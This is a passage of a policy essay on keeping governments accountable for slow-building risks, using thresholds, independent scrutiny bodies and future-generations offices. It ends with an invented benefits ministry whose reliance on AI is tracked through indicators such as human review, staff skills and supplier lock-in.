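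The Nunn–McCurdy provisions, an American law on weapons programmes dating from 1982, are stricter. The Pentagon must tell Congress when the unit cost of a major weapon rises by more than a set percentage. If the cost reaches 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original one, the programme ends unless the defence secretary certifies, among other things, that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. Congress added the original baseline in 2006 because the Pentagon had been avoiding breaches by resetting the current one.

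Defence secretaries have rarely let a programme end. By 2024 the estimated cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile had risen by 81%, to about $141 billion, and the Pentagon still certified the programme to continue. But it also withdrew an earlier approval and ordered the air force to restructure the programme, which it might not have done without the law. A threshold of this kind brings brief scrutiny and some corrections, but seldom a reversal.

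English hospitals are the standard example of how targets can go wrong. From 2004 they had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Waits fell a great deal, but staff also gamed the limit. Researchers found a spike of patients leaving in the last few minutes before it, which is hard to explain by medical need. Hospitals last met the standard, by then 95% of patients, in July 2015. Ministers kept the standard but more or less ignored it, and added an easier goal of 76% for March 2024.

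Still, gaming is not a good reason to do without thresholds. Because the 95% figure still exists, everybody can see how far English hospitals have slipped. Gaming also depends partly on how a threshold is designed. Staff have a stronger reason to cheat when missing a figure brings punishment than when it brings a visit from an auditor.

### Somebody who can disagree with ministers

The government can also choose figures it expects to meet, or leave a danger off the list. Heather Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, wanted an outside body to check the government's preparations, and called this her most important recommendation, according to Civil Service World. The Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* proposes that Parliament create the body by law. It would advise the governments of all four UK nations, assess how well prepared they were and recommend what they needed. It would start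 work within a year, before the law had passed.

A House of Lords committee had already proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, according to the UK Government's reply to the committee. The office would be headed by a chief risk officer, set standards and audit the government's preparations.

In January 2025 ministers accepted the need for independent advice but did not decide who should give it. They insisted that the government would always remain accountable for policy and spending. By July they had decided against a new statutory body. The Cabinet Office argued that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, the Public Accounts Committee and its own expert panels already provided scrutiny. It planned to add panels convened by the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body. Each would have an outside chair and members who read plans and interviewed officials,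 and the government would publish their conclusions where security allowed.

The panels were due to start work in April 2026. That month Jarvis (2026), in *UK Resilience Academy*, answered a parliamentary question about which plans the academy had scrutinised. He named none and mentioned only a pilot from the previous December. In July the Cabinet Office was still preparing to launch the full programme.

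The Inquiry asked for a body that would advise and assess, which would have left ministers to decide how to spend public money. Ministers are right that an unelected body shouldn't make those decisions. The panels are also weaker than they look, because the Cabinet Office decides when they meet and what they examine. Lord Harris, chair of the independent National Preparedness Commission, told the joint committee that the academy would be useful but would not solve the systemic problem.

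Neither the Inquiry's body nor the panels would have a clear right to tell ministers that a slow danger, such as the decline of the courts, belongs on the chronic list. The Inquiry's body would deal with nationwide emergencies, and the panels take their subjects from the classified assessment of acute risks. Giving a body that right would require very little. It could publish its own list of slow dangers every two years, and ministers would have to explain any difference from theirs.

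Britain already has something close to this for one chronic risk, climate change. Under a 2008 law, the Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts, advises on legally binding limits for emissions and reports on progress every year, and ministers must reply. British emissions are now about half their 1990 level, though part of the fall came before the law and much of it came from closing coal power stations. The committee has had less success with preparations for a hotter climate, which have no binding targets and which it has repeatedly called inadequate. This difference is some evidence that outside advice works better when ministers have a numerical target to meet.

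The Inquiry also wanted each parliament to receive a report, at least every three years, comparing the cost of accepting each risk with the cost of acting on it. The government answered that it already makes an annual statement to Parliament on resilience, and closed the recommendation. It did not mention the cost comparison.

Outsiders have taken on some of the checking. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* (2026) rates the government's progress on the Inquiry's first 36 recommendations. It lists 11 as on track, 13 as making moderate progress, six as making little progress and six as rejected by the government. The ratings are the campaign group's own, and a neutral auditor might rate the government more favourably. The Inquiry also monitors the replies to its recommendations, but it will eventually close, while the group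 plans to continue for years.

### Offices for people who can't vote yet

Some countries have created permanent institutions to represent long-term interests. A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and it created a Future Generations Commissioner to monitor them. The commissioner can review how a body makes decisions and then publish recommendations. The body has to follow them or say publicly why it won't, but the commissioner can't overturn its decisions.

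The best-known case is a proposed motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The commissioner opposed it, and in 2019 the first minister rejected it against the planning inspector's advice. He cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is unclear how much the commissioner influenced the decision. The law has been less useful in court, where a judge refused that same year to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure because she considered its duties too general for individuals to enforce.

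Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which began in 1993, during a deep recession, and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members come from different parties. Once in every electoral term, the government must present a report on long-term questions, and the committee responds to it. The committee handles few bills and controls no money, so other committees can ignore it. Its main effect is probably on the politicians who serve on it, but nobody has a good way of measuring that.

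Politicians can also abolish or weaken such offices. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after a single five-year term. Hungary reduced its version to a deputy ombudsman in 2012. Both posts had a basis in law, which evidently wasn't enough to protect them. These offices can persuade a government willing to listen, as Wales perhaps shows, but they are a poor defence against one that is weakening its own courts.

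### Four indicators for a ministry that uses AI

The invented benefits ministry, which gradually handed its decisions to an AI system, illustrates how owners and thresholds could work for AI. It began with 1,000 caseworkers and lost 15% of them every year. The figures in the table are invented, and no government has adopted them.

| Indicator | Fixed baseline (year 0) | Threshold | Owner | Response |
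|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions without human review | 0% | 25% | the ministry's most senior official | no further automation until the minister has explained the figure to parliament |
| Time needed to switch supplier | 3 months | 12 months | the government's central purchasing office | no contract renewal until a second supplier has handled live claims |
| Staff still able to decide a claim without AI | 1,000 | 800 | the ministry's head of operations | recruitment restarts, and each office works without AI for one week a year |
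| Wrong decisions that nobody can explain | 4 in a yearly sample of 1,000 decisions | 8 | the national auditor | a larger sample, then officials decide that type of claim until they find the cause |

The staffing threshold has to be well above the number of people the ministry needs, because replacements take time to train. Suppose the ministry wants at least 500 people who can do the work unaided, enough to handle half the claims if the system fails. New caseworkers need two years of training, and the ministry counts its staff once a year, so up to three years can pass between crossing the threshold and having replacements ready. Three years of losses at 15% leave 61% of the staff, so the ministry has to react at about 800 to stay above 500. The count falls below 800 in the second year, to 722, and 522 of the original staff remain when the new ones are ready. With a threshold of 500, the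 ministry would not react until the fifth year, when it would have 444 people left and replacements would still be two years away.

A threshold that works will therefore trigger an alarm when nothing seems wrong. In the second year the ministry is faster and more accurate than ever, so most ministers would regard the alarm as a nuisance. This is the best reason to agree on the response beforehand.

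The ministry also has to measure the baseline before the decline begins. If it started counting only in the fourth year, a 20% fall would not show up until the sixth, when 377 people were left. Many departments are already using AI, so some are losing the chance to measure their baselines.

The fourth row has a different weakness, which is that its threshold can be reached by chance. Even if the true rate of unexplained errors never changed, a sample of 1,000 decisions would contain eight or more unexplained errors in about one year out of twenty, so the response begins with a larger sample.

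British departments already publish some of the information such a table would need. Central departments have to publish records of the algorithmic tools that affect the public, including how people review the results, but by January 2025 they had published only 33, and the records don't count decisions. Contract notices give the price and length of a contract, but not how long it would take to leave. The civil service counts its staff by department and profession, but doesn't test who could still do the job unaided. The best data are on errors. The benefits department estimates every year how much it overpays and underpays because of its officials' mistakes, though it has no separate category for mistakes by AI.

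Most of the missing figures would have to come from drills. The ministry would move 2% of its claims to another supplier to learn how long switching takes, and turn the system off in one office for a day to learn who can still decide a claim.

Officials could game every row. Someone who signs 400 recommendations in a working day spends about a minute on each, yet the ministry could still report all of them as reviewed. An auditor can test for this by planting mistakes. If the auditor adds 200 wrong recommendations to the queue each month, and reviewers catch 180 a month in the first year but 90 a month in the fourth, they are checking less carefully. The same test would show whether officials were overruling fewer recommendations because the AI had improved or because they were checking less. The supplier figure also needs a check, because a ministry that buys from two AI companies still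 depends on a single cloud provider if both companies run on it.

Ministers might also reasonably ignore the thresholds because switching the system off would bring back the wrong decisions it prevents. The responses in the table mostly avoid this problem by letting the ministry keep using the AI while preserving its ability to stop.

### What to leave to the spies

Intelligence agencies can help with only a small part of this, because little in the table calls for secret information. They can find out whether a foreign state has secretly gained access to a supplier, recruited its engineers or stolen its models, and they should warn the owner of the indicator if it has. They can also test whether a supplier's security would keep out a capable attacker.

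Regulators and auditors are better placed to do the rest. A competition regulator can make it easier to switch suppliers throughout the market, which no single ministry can do. Auditors already have legal access to departments' records and can draw the samples and plant the mistakes. Parliament can write the thresholds and baselines into law, so that changing them takes a vote, and it can question the owners in public. It could start from the Public Accounts Committee's report on the government's relationship with its digital technology suppliers.

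Calling dependence on AI a national security matter might win it more attention but also reduce public scrutiny. The joint committee complained in March that it could not question the National Security Adviser in public about delivery, which it said had been possible in all previous parliaments. The government has since offered further private sessions and updates "where appropriate". Wilton Park reports that excessive classification already limits how far ministers and business leaders can engage with security questions. If a benefits ministry's staffing figures became security information, the claimants and caseworkers who know most about its mistakes could no longer check the figures.
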